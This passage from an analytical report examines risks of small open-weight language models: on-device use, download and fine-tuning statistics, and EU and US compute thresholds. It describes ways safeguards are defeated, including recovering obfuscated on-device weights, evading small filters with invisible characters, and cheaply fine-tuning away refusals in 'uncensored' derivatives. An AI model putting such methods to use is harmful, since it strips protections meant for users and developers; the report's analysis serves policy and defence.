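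Eleven days later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to the spread of tools like Artex, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Martin names no particular model or size. The mention of resellers supports the point about hosted access, since their customers can use a large closed model without dealing with its developer.

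The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no fundamentally new abilities. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. This is closer to the fraud example than to the 20-step attack, because the added harm comes from more attempts using methods that already worked. Cheap models are well suited to this, although the volume of attempts also makes the attacks easy to detect.

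Incident reports probably undercount misuse of small models. A company that sells access to a model can find misuse in its records and publish it, but nobody has such records for a model on a private laptop. The analysis of Artex partly avoids this problem because investigators looked at the attackers' systems. But they could study only the systems they found, and by early November more than 1,600 Artex control panels were visible on the internet. Attackers who leave their control panels exposed may not be typical, and more careful ones might prefer a private model. Investigators could make such evidence much more useful by publishing the exact model version they find on each system, since anyone can look up the size of an open-weight model.

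## On-device use as a reason for open release

A private copy of a model leaves no records for investigators, and the same privacy attracts ordinary users. Developers of small open models often say they chose the size so the models could run on phones and laptops. This explains the size, but developers need separate reasons for publishing the weights and for considering them low-risk.

### What a phone can run

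Ordinary smartphones have at most 24 GB of memory, according to *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), and the operating system and other apps need some of it. A model with 70 billion parameters would take up 35 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. By 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

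Memory also limits speed. A phone has to read nearly all of a model's weights to write each token, so it produces text faster when the file is smaller. Meta measured Llama 3.2 on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone, before and after quantization with SpinQuant, which transforms the weights so that a few extreme values do not ruin accuracy at low precision. The last column multiplies file size by speed to estimate roughly how much data the phone read each second.

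| Llama 3.2 version | File size | Memory in use | Wait for the first token | Tokens per second | Data read per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 16 bits | 2,358 MB | 3,185 MB | 1.0 s | 19.2 | 45 GB |
| 1B, SpinQuant | 1,083 MB | 1,921 MB | 0.3 s | 50.2 | 54 GB |
| 3B, 16 bits | 6,129 MB | 7,419 MB | 3.0 s | 7.6 | 47 GB |
| 3B, SpinQuant | 2,435 MB | 3,726 MB | 0.7 s | 19.7 | 48 GB |

The estimates are similar for all four files, which suggests that reading the weights was the main limit on speed. At a read speed of about 50 GB a second, an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would generate around 12 tokens a second.

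Compression reduces some abilities more than others. With SpinQuant, the 1B model's score for calling software tools fell from 25.7 to 15.9, while its score for following instructions fell only from 59.5 to 58.4. Meta's other quantized version, which had further training after compression, kept most of the tool-calling ability (23.7) but used 334 MB more memory than the SpinQuant version. Both quantized versions accept 8,000 tokens at a time, compared with 128,000 for the original.

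Battery life is another constraint, though the available figures are less useful. Google says the next version of Gemini Nano, its closed model for Android, uses up to 60% less battery than the previous one, but this relative figure does not show how long a phone would last.

Running a model on the device also has advantages that do not depend on these limits. Wang and colleagues note that the model can use personal data without sending it to a company's servers, that users avoid network delays, and that running the model costs less. The model also works without an internet connection.

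### What developers said in their releases

Meta expects people to use Llama 3.2 1B and 3B in "highly constrained environments, such as mobile devices", according to its model card, which gives writing assistants on phones as an example. Microsoft emphasized offline use when it released Phi-3 earlier in 2024. The smallest model in that family, Phi-3-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters and serves the same purpose as the small Llama models, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

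In 2025 Google followed with Gemma 3n, also for phones, and then with Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. Google says in the Gemma 4 launch post that these two models, the smallest in the family, use an effective 2 or 4 billion parameters at a time "to preserve RAM and battery life". It worked on them with its Pixel phone team and the chip makers Qualcomm and MediaTek, and says they run completely offline on phones and on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi.

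Google separately says it chose the Apache 2.0 license to give developers flexibility and control over their data, infrastructure and models. Those reasons apply equally to the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which is too large for a phone.

None of these statements includes the argument that a model is safe because it runs on a phone. Meta treated the small Llama models as lower-risk because they were less capable than the larger models it had tested, not because of the device they were intended for.

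### Closed models on the same devices

Apple has put a language model with about 3 billion parameters on its phones without openly licensing the weights. App developers can use the model through a software framework (Apple, 2025). According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the framework also lets them customize the model by training adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that leave the original model unchanged.

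A shared system model also saves memory. Two apps that each loaded their own copy of the quantized Llama 3.2 1B would use about 3.8 GB in total. If they both called a model provided by the operating system, they would need only one copy of the weights.

In 2026, Apple announced a new generation of models built with Google, two of them for devices. One again has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Its total is almost as large as that of the smaller gpt-oss model, so running on a device no longer guarantees that a model has a small parameter count.

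Google provides the best test because it releases closely related models, some open and some closed. Google says the closed Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, with a fast version built from E2B and a more capable one from E4B. Because the models have the same origin and the same memory and battery limits, but Google released only Gemma openly, on-device use cannot explain the difference in licensing.

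Releasing Gemma openly helps Google attract developers to Android. Google told developers that code they wrote for Gemma 4 would automatically work on phones with Gemini Nano 4, which it planned to launch later in 2026, so they could start building before those phones were available.

Closed models that run on devices also provide much of the privacy that supporters of open weights emphasize. In Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that Gemini Nano helps Chrome detect scams without sending users' data to the cloud. Gizmodo's *The Tiny AI Model That Lives Inside the Chrome Browser Hallucinates* quotes Google promoting the model for offline use.

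This arrangement also gives Google some control after release. Chrome downloads the model by default and can update it, so Google can replace a faulty version on most computers. Meta has no comparable way to update the copies of Llama 3.2 that people have downloaded.

### How well companies protect the weights they ship

A closed license does not stop users from extracting model weights stored on their own devices. A Hugging Face user, oongaboongahacker, uploaded a 1.78 GB copy of Gemini Nano for anyone to download (*Gemini-Nano / weights.bin*). According to the accompanying note, *Gemini Nano Extracted from Chrome Canary Version 128.0.6557.0*, the weights came from a test version of Chrome. The uploader claimed no rights to the model, but that would not stop someone from misusing it.

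App makers have left on-device models poorly protected for years. In 2020, *Mind Your Weight(s)* examined 46,753 Android apps and found that 41% of those with on-device models did not protect them. Many of the others protected them weakly, for example by using the same encrypted model in several apps. A later study extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026).

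Apple leaves some of its own models readable too. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante et al., 2026) reports readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files collected from Apple's operating systems and devices. These 368 models handle narrow tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. Their weights total about 370 MB, less than a single small language model. Apple may not consider them worth hiding, so the result is weak evidence about how well it protects its language model.

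Encrypting the model file protects the weights only until the model runs, because the device then has to decrypt them into memory, where an attacker who controls the operating system can copy them. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this copying with TrustZone, a feature of many phone chips that isolates part of the memory even from the operating system. A simple version added 11.6 seconds to the wait for Llama 3 8B's first token, because the system had to set aside protected memory and then load and decrypt the weights. By overlapping these steps with the model's computation, they reduced the added wait to between 5% and 28%, depending on the model and task, and text generation slowed by less than 5%. Better protection is therefore feasible, although the researchers tested it on a development board and did not try to stop physical attacks on memory.

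Other researchers have kept only light calculations in protected memory and sent disguised weights to the faster graphics chip. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that several of these schemes share a weakness. The disguises reorder and rescale the columns of each weight matrix, or add simple patterns to them, but leave much of each column's direction intact. An attacker can compare the disguised weights with the public model the company started from, then fine-tune the result on a small amount of data to get a copy that performs about as well as the protected model.

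This attack works only if the attacker has the public starting model. A company makes that model available when it publishes one model and ships a closed version of it, as Google does with Gemma 4 and Gemini Nano 4. (There is no indication that Google uses these disguises, and Zhou and colleagues tested models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.) But when the open model is nearly as capable as the closed one, a thief gains little by stealing the closed one.

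Researchers who study these protections mostly worry about companies losing valuable property. Extraction also matters for safety, because a closed license does not keep a phone model from people who would misuse it. A company that ships one to millions of people should test it assuming that somebody will extract and modify it. Opening the weights still makes misuse easier, because it provides a supported file, legal permission to modify it and a choice of fine-tuning tools, but the difference is smaller than for a model that never leaves the company's servers.

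### The same weights on a server

A phone limits how much one person can do with a model, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on more powerful hardware. Meta's download page for Llama 3.2 1B includes instructions for running the model on a server, and Google tells Gemma 4 users that its cloud "removes all compute ceilings".

A misuser could run many copies of a small model in a data center at low cost. If each copy of the quantized 1B model used as much memory as it did on the OnePlus 12, one 80 GB data-center chip could hold 41 copies, and 25 chips could hold more than a thousand. Renting 25 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $50 an hour. Server software can process many requests with one copy of the weights, so a misuser would need even fewer chips for the same output.

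More computation can also improve the answers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites research in which Llama 3.2 1B outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using tree search, which explores many possible continuations and pursues the most promising. Tree search works best when software can judge partial answers, so it would help more with mathematics than with persuasion. Still, testing a single quick answer on a phone could underestimate what the same weights can do on a server.

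Even a phone can be fast enough for simple misuse. The largest version of Puri's simulated Twitter campaign required about 10 million tokens. At 50.2 tokens a second, one OnePlus 12 could generate them in about 55 hours if heat did not slow it down.

The device a model is intended for is therefore poor evidence that the model is low-risk. A developer has to consider what people could do with both the original 16-bit weights and the compressed version, on any hardware they can afford.

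### Lighter safeguards

Meta treats a language model as one part of a system that should also include filters. For phones, it recommends "lighter system safeguards", such as Llama Guard 3-1B or its mobile-optimized version, which check the user's request and the model's answer for prohibited content.

Small filters are recommended for small models because device memory is limited. A 1-billion-parameter filter roughly doubles the memory needed to run a 1-billion-parameter assistant, and an 8-billion-parameter filter would be far larger than the assistant itself. But this advice also means that people with the smallest models get the smallest filters, even though small models are often worse at refusing harmful requests.

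The release documents give little evidence that this is good enough. Meta's model card gives no accuracy figures for the filter. It reports capability scores for the quantized models but no refusal rates, so it does not show whether compression weakened their safety training. Tests without a filter are more useful for phones, which may not have room for a second model. Google DeepMind says Gemma 4 did significantly better than Gemma 3n in such tests, but its model card gives no rates.

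Agyemang and colleagues' tests of Apple's text-message filters show how small classifiers can fail. The Indian English filter sorted all 20 test messages correctly, but inserting invisible characters changed its decision on 13 of them. The Brazilian Portuguese filter sorted only 55% correctly. Several of the filters also labeled 8 or 9 out of 10 phishing messages as ordinary transactions. Apple made these filters to identify promotional messages, and the Indian English one takes up less than 2 MB, so the failure rates do not carry over to Llama Guard. The results still suggest that any small filter should be tested against disguised text and in every language it is supposed to cover.

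A better filter would mainly protect people who use an honest developer's app, because someone who downloads open weights to cause harm can leave the filter out. Apple has more control over its model because app developers reach it through a framework that applies Apple's safeguards.

### What open weights add

Unlike a hosted service, a model that runs on the user's device can answer without a connection and without sending the user's data to a company's servers. A traveler without a signal, or a clinic that cannot send patient records elsewhere, may need such a model.

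Closed on-device models meet some of these needs, but only on hardware the company supports. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* explains that Apple's framework works on devices with Apple Intelligence enabled. Gemini Nano runs on 140 million devices, a small fraction of the billions of Android devices in use, although many of the others could not run an open model well either. With open weights, developers can choose other hardware, keep a version that works, and change the model more deeply than a company's framework allows. For example, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT used Gemma to make a model that works primarily in Bulgarian.

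These benefits can justify accepting some risk, especially for people who have no good alternative, but they are not evidence that the risk is low. The clinic would benefit just as much from a model that was also useful to criminals, so the developer still has to find out whether the model is useful to them.

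## Which model sizes people download and fine-tune

People download small models most, probably because phones and laptops can't run larger ones. The size of the lead depends on which models a study counts.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 open-weight language models released since ChatGPT and excludes image generators and models that cannot write text. By March 2026, people had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times from Hugging Face. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion alone for 33.8%.

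Hugging Face's own counts cover every kind of model and make small models look even more dominant. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion had 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which cites Hugging Face's August 2026 summer report. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports that, for the 50 most popular publishers, 92% of downloads were for models below 1 billion parameters and 70% were for models below 200 million.

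Many of these tiny models could not write a phishing email. The AI Wire cites all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three quarters as many as Lambert and Brand's 1,500 language models had in more than two years. For the models this presumption is about, the 75% share below 10 billion parameters is therefore a better guide than the 83% share below 1 billion.

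The typical downloaded model stayed small even as the average size rose sharply. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 to study 851,000 models of all kinds. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025 because some people had started downloading very large models. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

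The most popular text models vary widely in size. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, roughly the difference between 1.7 billion and 680 billion parameters. They argued that evaluations should not treat such different models as a single "open-weight" category of risk.

### The leaders in each size class

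Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded language models in each of seven size classes, as of May 23, 2026. The last column of the table shows the total downloads of the ten models in each class.

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Its downloads | Downloads of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 299 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 207 million | 844 million |
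| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152 million | 650 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68 million | 276 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22 million | 87 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 38 million | 78 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 million | 119 million |

Small models lead in downloads even when each size class has the same number of models. With ten models from each class, those under 10 billion parameters have 76% of the downloads, and those over 250 billion have 5%. But downloads do not fall steadily with size, since the largest class has more than either of the two classes just below it.

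To compare models of different sizes fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its class at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads of model m in the t days since its release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-place figure for its size class b. Qwen3.5-4B scored about 4 after 60 days because it had 6.3 million downloads and the tenth-place figure for its class was about 1.5 million. gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days. The score is useful for identifying popular large models, but it removes the effect of size by design. Estimating how many copies of a model are in circulation still requires the raw download counts, despite their faults.

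### What a download count measures

Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files as downloads, whether a person or a program makes them. A test suite that fetches a 1-billion-parameter model 50 times a day would add 18,250 downloads in a year, even if nobody reads its output. But a hosting company that fetches DeepSeek-R1 once and serves thousands of customers from that copy would add only one download.

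Both errors favor small models. Lambert and Brand explain that automated tests, bots and repeated downloads especially inflate small models' totals, because programmers pick models that load quickly and cost little. They say this is part of the reason a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

Longpre and colleagues corrected for some of this using Hugging Face's internal records. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, which would cut the test suite's total from 18,250 to 365. In some rankings they also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, because old software keeps downloading old models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, then ranked first with 2.8% of downloads. A compressed copy of Llama 3.2 1B had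 1.0%, the same as DeepSeek-V3. Small models remain popular in this ranking, but their lead over the largest models is much less obvious.

Mirrors and repackaged copies cause the opposite problem, since they spread one model's downloads over many pages. In the same ranking, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, while DeepSeek had 9.6%. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face had 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, and that Qwen had published only 54 of them. Counting only the developer's own pages will miss much of the use on home machines. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

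Reported totals vary by source. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that its models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's report that month counted about half as many derivatives. Alibaba may have included other platforms or used a looser definition of a derivative.

Likes are an even worse measure. The AI Wire notes that only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The sentence-comparing model with 1.55 billion downloads had 5,156 likes.

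### Whether GPT-2 is still popular

Old models stay near the top of the raw download counts for years. According to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. Some of the 13 may be older, because Hugging Face did not record upload dates before 2022.

Longpre and colleagues attribute most downloads of models released before 2023 to automated software. Their example is vLLM, a program for running language models. Its developers' automatic tests download OPT-125M, the smallest model in Meta's 2022 OPT family. Hardly anyone uses OPT-125M for anything except testing. The smallest GPT-2 is almost exactly the same size and just as convenient for a quick test.

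GPT-2's current rank is uncertain because Lambert and Brand exclude it for predating ChatGPT, and Longpre and colleagues use a one-year filter designed to remove most downloads of old models. The list of popular text models also changes faster than the list for all models, since Özcan and colleagues found that five of the top ten in July 2025 were less than a year old. If GPT-2 still ranks high in the raw counts, test software and teaching are more likely explanations than people using it for practical text generation.

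There is more real demand for newer small models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported that Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters were downloaded more than 750 million times in 2025. They counted only downloads within a year of a model's release, so decade-old habits can't explain the total. However, their public data included repeat downloads by the same user.

### Fine-tuned and uncensored versions

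A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise adapting another model. Qwen is now the most common starting point. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in the summer, according to Constellation Research, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. Google's models were second, with 82,506. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, and the total was above 170,000 by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网.

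Many derivatives are only conversions to another file format. Lambert and Brand excluded those, along with models with five or fewer downloads, and still found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

These counts are by developer, so they do not show which sizes people adapt. Individuals probably adapt mostly small models, because these are cheaper to fine-tune. Companies also adapt large ones. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

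Thousands of derivatives have been made without refusals, and their makers advertise them as "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that hundreds come from gpt-oss alone, but it does not break down the total by model size. Researchers could do so fairly easily, because most model pages name the base model. It would be worth weighting the result by downloads, since one uncensored version that a million people use matters more than a thousand that nobody uses.

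### Large models on hosting services

When Hugging Face (2026) announced its summer report, it claimed that small models "still dominate real-world usage". But according to The AI Wire, Hugging Face cautions in the report that activity on its site does not measure use through APIs or in private systems. The best public data on hosted use comes from OpenRouter, which records how many tokens each model processes for its customers. In that data, the order of model sizes is nearly the reverse of the order on Hugging Face.

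Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures for the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter. In June 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for as much as 75.6% of those models' tokens. By January 2026, DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, but Xiaomi's month-old MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, accounted for 27.2%. Models with more than 300 billion parameters therefore processed at least 58% of the ten models' tokens that month. Meta's share had been zero since August 2025, although Llama 3.1 8B was still one of the most downloaded language models in the world.

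Lambert and Brand write that all their usage data correlate strongly with downloads. This is true of their main comparison, between Chinese and American models, since both measures show China moving ahead, but usage and downloads don't correlate strongly when models are compared by size.

OpenRouter's figures, however, are biased toward large models, because someone who can run a 3-billion-parameter model on a laptop has little reason to pay for it online, while almost nobody can run DeepSeek-R1 at home. Longpre and colleagues did not use OpenRouter's figures because the service has a limited set of users and models and attracts traffic for models that lack an API elsewhere. Data on only the top ten models also leave out any use spread thinly over many small ones.

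Download counts are better evidence than token counts of how many copies people have made, and therefore of what a developer can no longer withdraw. Token counts are better evidence of how much people use models, at least where a hosting company can see that use. Nobody can count the tokens that private copies produce, so nobody can say whether small or large open models produce more text overall.

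### Testing the variants that people use

Developers have concentrated their most serious tests on variants that people download less. Meta cleared Llama 3.2 1B and 3B using tests of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. By May 2026 the two smaller models had at least 163 million downloads, nearly seven times as many as the larger one (24.5 million). OpenAI reported tests of catastrophic risk for gpt-oss-120b, which had 37.8 million downloads, but not for gpt-oss-20b, which had 68.3 million.

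This mismatch matters less for dangerous skills, because the largest variant's result can serve as an upper limit for the smaller ones, however many people use them. It matters more for faults that get worse as models shrink. The larger gpt-oss model got 78.2% of short factual questions wrong and the smaller one 91.4%. The average weighted by downloads is 86.7%, so a developer who measured only the larger model would underestimate how often a typical user gets a false answer.

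Nobody can test every open model, but testing the popular small variants separately would be manageable, because a few dozen models would cover a large share of downloads. About 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. The 30 leading language models in Lambert and Brand's three smallest size classes had 1.8 billion downloads combined.

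One reply is that nearly all of this use is harmless. Much of it is automated software testing, and much of the rest is probably by students, hobbyists and companies sorting documents. A high download count suggests that many people could misuse a model, but not that many people try to, or that those who do can cause serious damage. A developer with a limited budget for expert testing should spend it where a severe outcome is most plausible, which is usually the largest variant. OpenRouter's figures strengthen this reply because they show that the largest open models also have many users.

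The reply is persuasive about weapons and complex cyberattacks. It is weaker for fraud and harassment, where a tiny share of a very large number of users can still be a lot of people, and download counts don't measure that share. The thousands of uncensored versions show some demand for models that don't refuse, although many of the people who want one may be writing fiction or tired of needless refusals. A model's mistakes can also harm people who aren't misusing it, such as a student who believes a false answer from a 1-billion-parameter model. Tests for such mistakes are inexpensive enough to run on models of every size.

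## Compute and cost thresholds in AI law

Developers still mostly decide for themselves which models to test. The laws that limit this choice usually select models by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes), and some also use cost or revenue. Training compute grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so small models almost always fall below the strictest thresholds.

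### How to calculate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a reasonable estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how each parameter should change.

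The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept a calculation based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the share of that speed it achieves on average. For an H100, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% use. One chip then performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the main legal thresholds correspond to these costs:

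| Training compute | H100 hours | Rental cost | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 56,000 | $112,000 | EU guidelines on general-purpose models |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.6 million | $11 million | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 56 million | $112 million | US order of 2023; California and New York laws |

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but gives practical reasons for using it. Compute combines model size and data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Because developers plan their computing in advance, they can tell whether a model will cross a threshold before they finish training it, whereas they can't test its capabilities until there is a model to test. A high threshold also spares small developers, since few universities or startups can spend $112 million on a training run.

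### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

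A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. But the Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for exempting a highly capable model. This is sensible for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Act's criteria include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of registered users. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is software that helps a model use tools or work in steps. A small model with very many users could therefore qualify in principle, but people can run private copies of an open model without registering, so the model's reach would be hard to prove.

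The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission's draft proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest examples, which noncommercial groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. It considers 10²³ typical for a model with 1 billion parameters and a large amount of training data, so the threshold is partly a limit on model size. The threshold is only indicative, so a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else, and an unusually versatile model below 10²³ can still qualify.

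A developer whose model crosses the lower threshold must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and inform companies that build on the model. The developer must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Crossing this threshold does not require the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties, and from appointing an EU representative if they are based elsewhere, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and the license must let anyone use, modify and share the model without payment. Research-only licenses do not qualify, nor do licenses that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.2 license has such a clause, at 700 million monthly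 users, so the model probably does not qualify. Gemma 4's Apache license meets the licensing condition.

The Commission argues that open release already provides much of the transparency these duties are meant to achieve. That is a fair reason to require less paperwork, but it does not address misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluation triggers should be more conservative for open weights, because developers cannot control them after release. The AI Act, however, applies the same compute threshold to open and closed models.

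Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, which would include Llama 3.2. In July 2026, *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gave 10²³ as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models.

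### Which side of the line Llama 3.2 is on

Meta trained the Llama 3.2 models on up to 9 trillion tokens, which gives these estimates:

1B: 6 × 1.23 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

3B: 6 × 3.21 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

By this formula, the 3B model is above the 10²³ threshold and the 1B model is about a third below it. Both are far below the 10²⁵ threshold, and the 3B model would have needed 58 times as much compute to reach it.

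The hardware method gives a different answer. Meta reports 370,000 H100 hours for the 1B model and 460,000 for the 3B. Under the Commission's assumptions, those are 6.6 × 10²³ and 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the 1B model is well above the lower threshold. The Commission seems to have done this calculation itself. One of its unnamed examples, labelled "Model H", also has 1 billion parameters and used 370,000 H100 hours, and the Commission estimates its compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

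The two official methods therefore give results that differ tenfold for the same small model, putting it on opposite sides of the threshold. For both to be right, Meta's chips would have had to run at only about 5% of their peak speed. The reported hours may include work that the formula leaves out, but only Meta has the records needed to check. The Commission lets developers choose either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

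The answer also depends on whether the compute used to train other models counts. Meta pruned both small models from Llama 3.1 8B and used that model and the 70B version as teachers. If Meta trained each of these larger models on 15 trillion tokens, the 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the 70B about 6.3 × 10²⁴.

| Compute included, by formula | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's own training | 6.6 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²³ |
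| Plus the 8B model it was pruned from | 7.9 × 10²³ | 8.9 × 10²³ |
| Plus the 70B teacher | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |

For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission counts the training behind any weights that a model starts from, so the 8B parent should count. It does not count the training of a teacher that a developer uses only for distillation. Neither choice matters here, since even the largest total is below 10²⁵. (Generating the teachers' outputs took another 86,000 chip hours, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which doesn't change the result either.)

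For the lower threshold, the guidelines count only compute that directly changes the model's parameters. They do not specify whether this includes the original training of weights that remain after pruning. But the Commission generally treats a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, which starts with the first large training run. On that reading, the parent's training would count, and the 1B model's compute would be almost eight times the threshold.

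Excluding the compute used to train teacher models leaves a larger gap. For a small model distilled from a powerful closed one, such as Muse Glimmer, only the small model's own training compute counts. The Commission partly closes this gap by counting the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, including data it discards. But generating text usually takes far less compute than training the model that produces it.

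The lower threshold follows size only loosely, as two other small models show. The Commission's "Model C" has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the same figures as Qwen3-0.6B. Its training compute is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold. Gemma 3 4B has nearly seven times as many parameters, but Google trained it on 4 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold.

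Compute does not reliably rank models by capability either. Qwen3-1.7B, which matches another of the Commission's examples, took about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored 40.2 on MMLU-Pro with its thinking mode off. Gemma 3 4B scored 43.6 with about a quarter of the training compute. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, so some of its ability comes from compute that the formula does not count.

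The thresholds also do little about modified versions. Someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes legally responsible for the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.2 1B, a third is about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP by the formula. Fine-tuning it once on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly 30 million times less. A person could therefore remove a model's refusals and stay far below the limit. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it.

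### American thresholds

American rules have mostly used 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Rule | Main threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | Vetoed in September 2024 |
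| California's SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue | In effect since January 2026 |
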